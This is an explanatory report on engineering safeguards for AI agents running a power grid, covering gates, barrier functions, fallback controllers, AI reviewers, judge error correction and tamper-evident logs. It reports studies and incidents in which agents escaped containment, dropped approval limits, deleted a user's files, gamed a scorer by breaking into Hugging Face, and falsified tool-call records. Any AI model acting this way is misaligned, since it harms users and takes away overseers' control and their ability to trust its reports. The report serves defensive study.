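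A sandbox is an isolated environment in which software can run without affecting the real system. It is useful for code because a command's text may reveal little about what the command will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's requests to the operating system. It applies the effects to the real files if they comply with the rules and discards them otherwise.

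One of Tether's rules allows uploads of public files only. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the "sensitive" label moved with the copied data. In tests on coding tasks, it blocked every attack it was designed to cover, and it wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. It does not cover actions whose effects it cannot trace in detail, such as some database queries, or harmful acts that break no rule about data.

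Sandboxes can also fail. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents affected real systems after defeating their containment or using network access that someone had left open. Ordinary safeguards were weakened or switched off in these tests. For the control room, this means the agent's computer should have no network route to the switchgear except through the gate.

### Rules that software can enforce

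Someone has to write the gate's rules in a form that a computer can apply. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for this purpose. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. A rule for the town could look like this:

```
rule @protect_main_line
trigger
    open_breaker
check
    predicted_main_line_flow_above(100)
enforce
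    stop
end
```

Before the agent opens any breaker, the software predicts the resulting flow and ends the task if the prediction exceeds 100 MW. This would catch the plan that opens the breakers before the generator starts. Instead of ending the task, the software could ask a person, run a predefined action, or tell the model to re-examine its plan, though this last option is weaker because it relies on the model again. The rule is short, but most of the difficulty is in the function that predicts the flow, which somebody has to write and test separately.

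Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. Given risky instructions, a coding agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. That is 91% of the programs left after excluding two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

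In tests on a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules also kept a simulated vehicle within the law in all eight scenarios tested. Each check took a few milliseconds. Rules written by a language model were cruder. One banned the robot from pouring any liquid, even onto a houseplant, and another made the vehicle stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres.

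*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds formal verification. A language model turns a written safety request into a policy function and a contract, and a program verifier tries to prove that the function meets the contract. For the town, the contract could require the function to return "deny" whenever the predicted flow exceeds the limit. The proof does not cover the run-time step in which another language model fills in the function's inputs from the agent's data. If that model enters 95 MW where the solver returned 130 MW, the function will still meet its contract but will give its approval based on the wrong flow.

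Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation on a benchmark of attacks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.1% of its legitimate tasks. Ending the task at the first violation stopped every attack but reduced task success to zero. Blocking only the suspicious tool call stopped every attack with 44.6% task success. Asking the agent for a new plan raised task success to 62.1% but let 11.9% of attacks succeed. Blocking the call and asking for a new plan stopped every attack and gave the highest task success, 63.3%. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof, so the benchmark does not show how much the proof adds.

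Rules written automatically can be unworkable. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn company policies into rules. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating users, so no conversation could start. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline. With the remaining rules in place, the share of the agent's changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. On separate banking tasks with no attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks this could be due to chance.

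A gate can also improve an agent's performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking a bad action can stop an agent from corrupting a database so that its task can't be completed. Yu and colleagues report that four hand-written gates in that study raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

### Keeping a margin

A simple threshold permits any flow up to 100 MW. A control barrier function also limits how quickly the flow may approach the threshold. Let h be the remaining margin, which for the main line is 100 MW minus the flow. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) gives the condition for a system that acts in separate time steps:

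h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The number γ is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. Suppose the older line is out and the generator is at its full 40 MW, so the main line carries 90 MW and the margin is 10 MW. With γ = 0.3, at least 7 MW of margin must remain after the next step, so the flow can be at most 93 MW. After the second step, at least 4.9 MW must remain, so the limit is 95.1 MW. After n steps, the flow can be at most 100 − 10 × 0.7^n MW, which approaches 100 MW without reaching it.

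A system that starts within its limits and meets the condition at every step stays within them (*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, 2026). A smaller γ keeps the system further from the limit, while γ = 1 lets it reach the limit in a single step.

A safety filter uses this condition to correct commands. According to *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, the filter changes the model's command as little as possible before it reaches the equipment. If the agent tried to save fuel by cutting the generator's output from 40 to 33 MW in one step, the flow would jump to 97 MW. The filter would allow a cut to 37 MW now and to 34.9 MW at the next step.

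The method suits gradual adjustments better than switching. In the repair plan, opening the first breaker raises the flow on the main line from about 67 to 95 MW. With γ = 0.3, the condition would allow at most about 77 MW, so it would forbid a plan that stays within the limit throughout. The engineers would need a γ of at least about 0.85 for that step, or a different kind of check for breakers.

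The guarantee depends on accurate sensors. If the meter reads 90 MW when the true flow is 98 MW, the filter will permit a rise of 3 MW and the line will carry 101 MW. If the meter is never wrong by more than 2 MW, engineers can allow for the error by treating a reading of 90 MW as 92 MW, but they cannot do this for a frozen meter, because its error has no fixed limit.

The filter also needs a model of how each command changes the flow. Many grid studies use a simplified model called DC power flow, which assumes that voltages stay near their normal values and differ little in angle across each line (*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*, 2026). A serious disturbance can break these assumptions. Demand can also change between steps, and a rise of 8 MW would take the line's flow from 93 to 101 MW. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) handles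 such changes by bounding how far the system can move before the next step and tightening the condition to match.

Finally, the filter can work only if at least one available command satisfies the condition. If the generator is already at 40 MW and demand rises from 130 to 145 MW, the main line will carry 105 MW whatever the filter does with the generator.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

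In the Simplex design, a monitor can take control away from the agent. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the town, the agent would be the high-performance controller. The safe controller might run the generator at 40 MW and disconnect customers from an agreed list until the main line carries at most 90 MW. This would waste fuel and inconvenience people, but engineers could test the controller thoroughly. *ADMITBench* (2026) notes that one version, Black-Box Simplex, works even without access to the high-performance controller's inner workings, which are usually unavailable for a commercial language model.

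The monitor must switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose disconnecting customers takes three minutes and demand can rise by 2 MW a minute. The flow could rise by 6 MW before they are disconnected, so to keep the line within its 100 MW limit, the monitor must switch by the time the flow reaches 94 MW. If it waits until 96 MW, the flow could reach 102 MW even if the fallback controller works correctly.

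The fallback controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can always recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers have worked out this region. Some systems calculate the possible future states while they run, a method that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls real-time reachability.

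Sometimes no safe fallback exists. If the main line fails while the older line is out, no controller can keep the town supplied. A fallback controller that depends on the same frozen meter as the agent may fail too. Doing nothing is a poor fallback if the current state is unsafe. For example, if the breakers open before the generator starts, a gate that then blocks every command will leave the main line overloaded.

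*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) argues that existing guardrails for language models typically detect unsafe behaviour without specifying what to do next. A control-room operator should confirm that every stage of the plan has a fallback before the first breaker opens.

### Checkpoints and rollback

Computing centres can undo many of an agent's mistakes. A long simulation regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything it needs to resume. If an agent changes a setting and crashes the job 50 minutes after the last checkpoint, the centre can restore the old setting and restart from the checkpoint, losing 50 minutes of work. Pan and colleagues list rollback, which means restoring an earlier state, among the controls for agents. They also list a related technique called Transactional No-Regression, which aims to ensure that an agent's changes never leave the system worse than before.

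Rollback restores only what the system has saved. It cannot recall a message that has already been sent, so Tether holds back outgoing network requests until it has checked the command. A checkpoint may also contain the mistake if the agent corrupted the data before the system saved it, so it helps to keep several older checkpoints.

A power grid has no saved copy to restore, and no command can repair an overheated line. A reversing command is a new action with its own dangers, because reclosing the breakers would make the older line live while the crew is on it. The gate therefore has to check a reversing command as strictly as the original one.

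### Safeguards inside the model

Developers also train safeguards into the model. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests, and internal circuit breakers interrupt the patterns of activity that lead to harmful output. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge. Al-Refai and colleagues report that one method, RMU, reduced scores on tests of hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge to roughly the level of guessing, while mostly preserving general ability. Tamper-resistant training aims to keep such protections in place when someone retrains the model. Attackers can still get around some of these safeguards, and strings of text that defeat refusal training in small open models sometimes work on large commercial ones too. The bigger limitation for engineering is that these methods mostly address harmful requests. A request to open an electrical breaker for a repair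 crew is legitimate, and refusal training doesn't help the model notice that it has picked the wrong breaker.

### Measuring whether the limits work

Suppose the town's gate received 1,000 proposals in a year, and independent engineers later judged 40 of them unsafe. The gate blocked 36 of these and 48 of the 960 safe proposals. In one of the four misses, a breaker opened while the generator was supplying only 20 MW, and the main line carried 110 MW until the fallback controller raised the generator's output.

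| Measure | Definition | Result in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Interception rate | Unsafe proposals blocked, divided by all unsafe proposals | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Missed severe actions | Number of unsafe actions that got through and could have caused severe harm | 1 |
| False-alarm rate | Safe proposals blocked, divided by all safe proposals | 48 of 960, or 5% |
| Time to detect | Time from the start of the unsafe condition to the alarm | 20 seconds |
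| Time to contain | Time from the alarm until the system is back within its limits | 4 minutes |

Of the 84 blocks, 48 (57%) were false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate looks low. An operator who finds that most blocks are mistaken may start overriding them without much thought. The interception rate counts a badly formatted command the same as an order to energise a line under repair, so severe misses need to be counted separately. Together, the two times must fit within the equipment's limits, and the slowest cases matter more than the average. The gate lowers the overall failure rate less if it tends to fail on the same cases as the agent.

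In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded attacks on GPT-4o through a monitor with five general rules requiring approval before risky actions such as payments or deletions. Among 1,931 successful attacks, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful step in 52.4%, only at that step in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. A monitor that only warns people would have given advance notice in about half the cases, usually by a single tool call. A gate that holds each call until the check is complete might have stopped 70.1%, because it could also block attacks detected only at the final step.

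The same rules also raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs, and in 79.2% of harmless banking runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor could not tell approved payments from unapproved ones. Improving the records might therefore reduce false alarms more than refining the rules would.

Simulations can make false alarms look rarer than they would be in real use. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a system for controlling robots rejected no permitted actions in 1,000 simulated trials, although 17 unauthorised actions passed its admission check. The paper attributes the lack of false alarms to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and predicts false alarms in real use.

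## Using one AI system to check another

An action gate enforces only rules that someone has written as code. Suppose the repair in the town has run late and the crew has just texted to ask for ten more minutes, but the agent proposes to put the older line back into service. The power-flow check would pass the command because every flow would stay within its limit, but a second language model that reads the message could flag the conflict.

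Engineers use a second model in two ways. A reviewer model examines an agent's proposed action and can block it or refer it to the operator. A judge model grades recorded test runs, often thousands of them, so that engineers can estimate how often the agent breaks a rule. A reviewer's worst error is missing a dangerous action. A judge's errors distort the measured rate, which could lead a utility to approve an unsafe agent or reject a sound one.

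### How often two checkers miss the same problem

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of unsafe proposals. If their misses are independent, a share p² gets past both, or 1% when p is 10%. In practice, more tend to get past both, because a proposal that is hard for one reviewer to judge is often hard for the other.

The correlation between their misses, ρ, measures this tendency. Score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is the share of proposals that both miss, minus p². Since the two variances are equal, the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance:

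ρ = (share both miss − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

share both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. Out of 1,000 unsafe proposals, the first reviewer misses 100. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, but one with ρ = 0.5 catches only 45. If nobody has measured ρ, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

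*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) estimates ρ by averaging the correlations between pairs of agents over many tasks. The town's engineers could do something similar by giving both reviewers the same few hundred unsafe switching plans and counting how many both miss.

Differences in information, method and training can all lower ρ, but they protect against different problems. A reviewer that reads the meter's log instead of the agent's summary can notice that the reading has stayed at exactly 92 MW for an hour. A solver that recomputes the flows will not repeat a language model's arithmetic error. A model with different training may interpret an ambiguous request differently. But if two models from different companies both receive only the figure "92 MW", neither can tell that the meter is frozen.

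### Evidence of shared failures

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Engineers had hoped that a vote among such versions would cancel out individual mistakes. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

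*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how much the choice of model matters for AI agents. Two agents worked in sequence on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and ordinary code scored each agent's work. When both ran on the same small model from Mistral, one failed on 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. The correlation between their failures was 0.92.

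Replacing the second agent's model with one from Google lowered the correlation to 0.82, and both agents still failed on 33% of tasks. Switching to another company's model was not consistently better than switching to a different model from the same company.

The first agent may have caused some of these double failures by handing a bad result to the second. This cannot be the whole explanation, since agents that worked separately also tended to fail on the same tasks. The experiment is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because the agents were doing tasks rather than checking each other's work, and most of the models were small.

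Panels of judges show the same pattern. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judge models, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At the overall correlation (ρ) of 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes, because the formula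 approaches 1/ρ as the number of judges grows.

A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard statements. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, failed in 30 of 70. A majority vote of the three failed once in 70 runs. Voting protected against the weaker models, but a designer who already knew which model was best would have gained nothing from it. The test included only seven such substances, too few to establish how large the difference is. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculate that if the software that combines the votes failed on 5% of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model.

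A majority vote is probably the wrong rule for the town's gate. If only one of three reviewers notices the crew's message, a majority vote would put the line back into service. Letting any reviewer block an action is safer but adds false alarms. Two reviewers that each wrongly block 5% of safe proposals could together block up to 10% of them.

### What agents lose when they pass work on

An AI reviewer often sees another agent's report instead of the original records. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits an agent's risk of error into a part that is unavoidable given the information the agent has and a part that comes from using that information badly. A reviewer that has only the report can reduce only the second part.

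They tested this on eight scheduling problems, in which a planner assigned appointments using short reports about outside providers. The planner was right on five. A reviewer with the same reports was also right on five, because the planner had already made the best possible use of them. A reviewer that could open the original records was right on all eight, after reading 2.25 more records on average. Eight problems are very few, but the argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on the size of the test. Pan and colleagues cite a related result from the same researchers, which shows that without new information from outside, a chain of agents cannot outperform a single ideal decision-maker who has everything the chain started with.

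Ao and colleagues also show that two reports of the same length and accuracy can leave very different amounts of work for the next agent. In the town, "main line at 92 MW" and "main line reading unchanged since 12:50" are both short and true, but only the second gives a reviewer reason to suspect the meter.

Limits on authority can disappear along a chain in much the same way. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which some actions required the user's explicit approval. For example, an agent might be asked to draft a referral letter but not to fax it. There was no attacker, and the agents had access to both the permitted and the forbidden tools.

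On average across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and groups of equal agents in 0.7%. In hierarchies, where supervising agents divide the work among others, the rate was 11.7%. It rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also completed the required work in 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for groups of equals, so a team that measured only completion would prefer them.

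More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Deeper hierarchies did not lose restrictions more often, but they had more agents that could act on instructions with the restrictions missing. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the hierarchy took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks, even though the lead agent often dropped the restriction. When the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work under the same lead, the rate was 24.9%. Testing only the lead model would therefore have been misleading about the team's behavior.

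Xu and colleagues connect this to an incident in July 2026. A user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

Two defences reduced the number of reserved actions the agents took. Comparing every tool call with the user's original request reduced them for every model, but lowered task completion by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Passing a list of permissions from agent to agent eliminated them, but the agents tightened the list so much at each handoff that it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required.

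A reviewer in the control room likewise needs the operator's own words. The operator might ask the agents to prepare the switching but open nothing until she approves, and the lead agent might pass this on as "take the older line out by 14:00". A reviewer that receives only the lead agent's version has no reason to object when an agent opens a breaker without her approval.

### How judge errors distort a measured rate

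Suppose engineers run the grid agent through 10,000 simulated repairs and it breaks a rule in 1% of them. A judge model catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the clean runs.

| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean run | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.85% of runs, nearly six times the true violation rate, and only 90 of its 585 flags (about 15%) are correct. As with the gate's false alarms, there are so many clean runs that the false flags outnumber the violations the judge catches. These false flags can also hide progress. If the engineers halved the true violation rate to 0.5%, the flagged rate would fall only from 5.85% to 5.43%.

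A human-labelled sample can correct the estimate. People label some of the runs, and engineers compare these labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate its catch rate and its false-flag rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then apply a formula first published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

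For the grid agent, this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%. Lee and colleagues tested the method on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The raw verdicts of one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave biased estimates of how often people preferred each of six chatbots, and the correction removed most of the bias.

For rare violations, the correction needs a very large sample. If the engineers estimate the 5% false-flag rate from 500 clean runs, their estimate could fall anywhere from about 3% to 7% by chance, and the corrected violation rate anywhere from zero to about 3%. People could get a narrower range with about the same amount of work by ignoring the judge and labelling 500 runs chosen at random. They would expect to find about five violations, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.3% and 2.3%.

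Lee and colleagues calculate when using a judge for this purpose beats using human labels alone. Even with unlimited judged runs, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both violations and clean runs helps only if the true violation rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 1%, the judge would have to be right slightly more than 99% of the time on both. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Violations in safety-critical engineering are mostly rare, and judges are least useful for measuring rare violations.

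The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled sample as on the runs it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this assumption can fail when the model under test changes. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the difference between its catch rate and its false-flag rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Reusing one labelled sample for both models could make the less accurate one look clearly better. The town's engineers would therefore need fresh human labels whenever they changed the model behind their agent, or at least enough to check whether the judge's error rates had changed.

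Xu and colleagues published a rare comparison between an AI judge and human labelers on full agent runs. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed with the human labels in 92% of cases on whether an agent had disclosed sensitive information to the wrong audience. It caught every such disclosure, but 22% of its flags were wrong. On whether a restriction had been lost, it missed one loss in six, and 4% of its flags were wrong. Problems were common in these samples, and over a quarter of the cases in the first were real disclosures. If only 1% had been, and the judge had wrongly flagged the same share of the other cases, more than nine in ten of its flags would have been wrong.

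### Where AI review helps

A judge with many false alarms can still save people a lot of work if they use its flags to choose which runs to read. In the grid example, engineers would find 90 of the 100 violations by reading the 585 flagged runs, which are only 6% of the total. They would also need to read a random sample of the passed runs, because the ten missed violations may be of a kind that the judge never catches.

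A second reviewer is useful even when its errors overlap with the first one's. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, it still cuts the share of missed proposals from 10% to 5.5%. The panel in SynthAVE outperformed each of its members, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. A model can also continuously read every proposal, every crew message and the full trajectory behind each command. No control room could afford to employ a person to do this.

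Disagreement between reviewers is especially useful because it shows an operator where to look. If one reviewer approves a plan and another objects that the crew is still working on the line, she can call to check. Pan and colleagues recommend preserving dissent so that an objection reaches a person instead of being averaged out. Agreement is much weaker evidence, as the 51 items that fooled all nine judges show.

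AI reviewers should therefore be able to block a command or ask a person to decide, but not to release a command that the gate has blocked. The town then loses some time if a reviewer objects by mistake, but every other check still applies if it approves a command by mistake.

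## Records, explanations and outside audits

After an incident, investigators have to work out what happened from whatever the systems stored at the time. In the gate's one severe miss in the town, a breaker opened before the generator was ready, and the main line carried 110 MW for about four minutes. The agent may have requested the command too early, the gate may have used a wrong reading, or the operator may have overridden a warning. Investigators cannot tell which from the state of the grid afterwards, because the breaker would be open in all three cases.

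### What a record has to hold

Al-Refai and colleagues call for traceable tool calls, logs that reveal tampering, numbered policy versions and documented changes to the agent's memory, so that people can reconstruct a decision and see who was responsible for it. The record for a normal breaker command in the town might look like this:

| Part | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Crew's message of 10:05, in full: older line open at both ends and earthed by 14:00 | Who asked for what? |
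| Data and versions | Main line 67 MW, older line 28 MW, generator 35 MW, all measured at 13:41:52; network model of 3 June; summer rating of 100 MW | Which facts did the plan rest on? |
| Model and tools | Exact model version; instructions version 14; solver version 3.2; gate rules version 9 | Which system was running? |
| Tool calls | Solver run at 13:41:55 with all its inputs; result 95 MW on the main line | Where did the numbers come from? |
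| Checks | Gate reread the meters at 13:42:14, predicted 95 MW and found no broken rule | Did the safeguards work? |
| Approvals | Operator's signed approval at 13:42:05, with the text on her screen | What did she agree to? |
| Action | One command to open the north breaker, released at 13:42:15 | What did the equipment receive? |
| Outcome | Breaker open at 13:42:16; main line at 95 MW by 13:42:20 | What happened next? |

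The record keeps two sets of readings because the agent used one to plan and the gate used the other to decide whether to block the command. If they differ, the investigator can see whether the grid changed between the two sets or a meter failed. The log also needs to include every command the gate blocked, since a run of blocked commands may be the first sign of a fault.

An investigator can repeat the solver run and should get 95 MW again. Repeating the agent's reasoning is less reliable, because a language model may produce a different plan from the same inputs, so the log has to store what the model wrote. The log also has to identify the model's version because, as Pan and colleagues point out, evidence about reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change. If the supplier updated the model in June and the log records only the product's name, nobody can tell whether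 the tests from May applied to the system that opened the breaker.

### Hash-chained logs

A person who made a mistake may want to change the log, and an agent with access to it could do so too. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. With a good hash function, a small change to the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same fingerprint.

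1. The logging software starts with an agreed value, h₀.
2. When entry e₁ arrives, the software combines it with h₀ and computes the fingerprint h₁ = H(h₀, e₁).
3. It does the same for each later entry, so that hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ). Each value depends on every entry before it.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest value to somebody outside the control room, such as a neighbouring utility.
5. An auditor later recomputes the chain from the stored entries and compares the result with the outside copy.

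A toy version starts with 10. For each entry, it multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the flow on the main line and keeps the last two digits. During the incident, the line carried 78 MW before the breaker opened, 110 MW afterwards, and 95 MW once the generator had caught up.

| Entry | True flow | Chain value | Altered flow | Chain value after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 MW | 48 | 78 MW | 48 |
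| 2 | 110 MW | 46 | 95 MW | 31 |
| 3 | 95 MW | 17 | 95 MW | 12 |

Changing the embarrassing 110 to 95 also changes every later value in the chain. A computer could recompute the whole chain in moments, but the new chain would end in 12. The neighbouring utility received 17 that afternoon, so the mismatch would expose the change. With only two digits, an alteration has roughly a one in a hundred chance of passing by luck. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77 possible values, so a chance match is extremely unlikely.

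The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the software sent it. If the software sends a value every minute, someone could still rewrite entries from the last minute before a crash. Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent, so the deletion is easy to hide unless the outside copy shows that the chain used to be longer.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the main line's meter froze at 92 MW, the chain will preserve the frozen reading. It also cannot reveal an event that never reached the log, such as a technician opening a breaker by hand. To find such events, the auditor has to compare the log with a separate source, such as the memory in the breaker's protection equipment.

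### What one investigation could reconstruct

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the records. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

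The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

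The records also help explain the motive for the attack. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Hugging Face's access logs alone could hardly have shown this. The transcripts also show that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

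The choice of records affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts (some of them duplicates) from a search for any use of the message board. METR substantially revised its report as a result. The investigators had also mistaken one agent's name for a project phase, which they discovered only on their third visit. A log that gave every agent a fixed identifier would have prevented this error.

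The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not rule out that agents had edited the board, because OpenAI copied it only after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12.

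In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent had falsified the record of a tool call. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when they reached storage. This is a strong reason for the town to have the gate and the breakers write the log, on a computer the agent cannot reach.

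Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attacking agents ran on. It overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart, invented differences between two datasets, and tended to describe the agents' deception too charitably. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. METR says nobody could have covered the material in the time available without the model's help.

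The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether its planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine root causes too, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. The investigation describes in detail what the agents did, but an engineer deciding whether to keep using similar agents would also need answers to the excluded questions.

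### Measuring an audit trail

A utility could test its audit trail before it needs one. The results below are invented for the town.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Consequential actions linked to a valid authorisation, divided by all consequential actions | 190 of 200, or 95% |
| Completeness | Records with every required part, divided by all records | 180 of 196, or 92% |
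| Tamper detection | Planted alterations that auditors find, divided by all planted alterations | 24 of 25, or 96% |
| Blind reconstruction | Staged incidents that investigators explain correctly from the records alone, divided by all staged incidents | 17 of 20, or 85% |

The 200 actions in the first row come from the breakers' own memory. The agent's log holds only 196 of them. Dividing by the log's total would raise the result to 97%, so losing records would raise the score. The term "consequential" also needs a fixed definition. In the town, it could cover any command that moves a breaker or changes the generator's output.

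Blind reconstruction is the most demanding of the four. Engineers stage an incident in a simulator, so that they know the true cause, and give the log to investigators who were not involved. The investigators answer fixed questions, such as which reading was wrong and who could have stopped the command. Twenty exercises are too few for a precise score, because with 17 successes the true rate could plausibly lie between about 62% and 97%. The failures are probably more useful than the score, because each one points to something the log should have contained.

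Very little of this has been tested in published work. The nearest thing to a traceability test is a check in the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of relevant message-board activity. This check links messages to agents, but a utility would need to link actions to the people who authorised them. The same investigation provides slight evidence about tamper detection, since its automated search missed at least one agent known to have falsified tool calls. Blind reconstruction seems to be untested for AI agents, and none of the grid agents described earlier has a traceability score.

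### Visible reasoning and faithful reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what is called a chain of thought. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the action. A readable one can still be unfaithful. For example, the grid agent might write that it chose to open the north breaker first "to limit the voltage change", when it had copied the sequence from an old work order in its files. An auditor who believed that explanation would look for a fault in the voltage data.

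Al-Refai and colleagues accordingly separate explanations that merely rationalise an outcome from those that give testable evidence. One way to test a trace is to change a single input and see whether the action changes. If it does, a faithful trace should mention that input:

faithfulness = (changed actions whose trace mentions the input) / (all changed actions)

If engineers removed the old work order from 200 test cases and the plan changed in 50 of them, the work order influenced those 50 plans. If the original traces mentioned the work order in 15 of those 50 cases, faithfulness would be 30%. The engineers would have to run each case several times, because plans also vary by chance.

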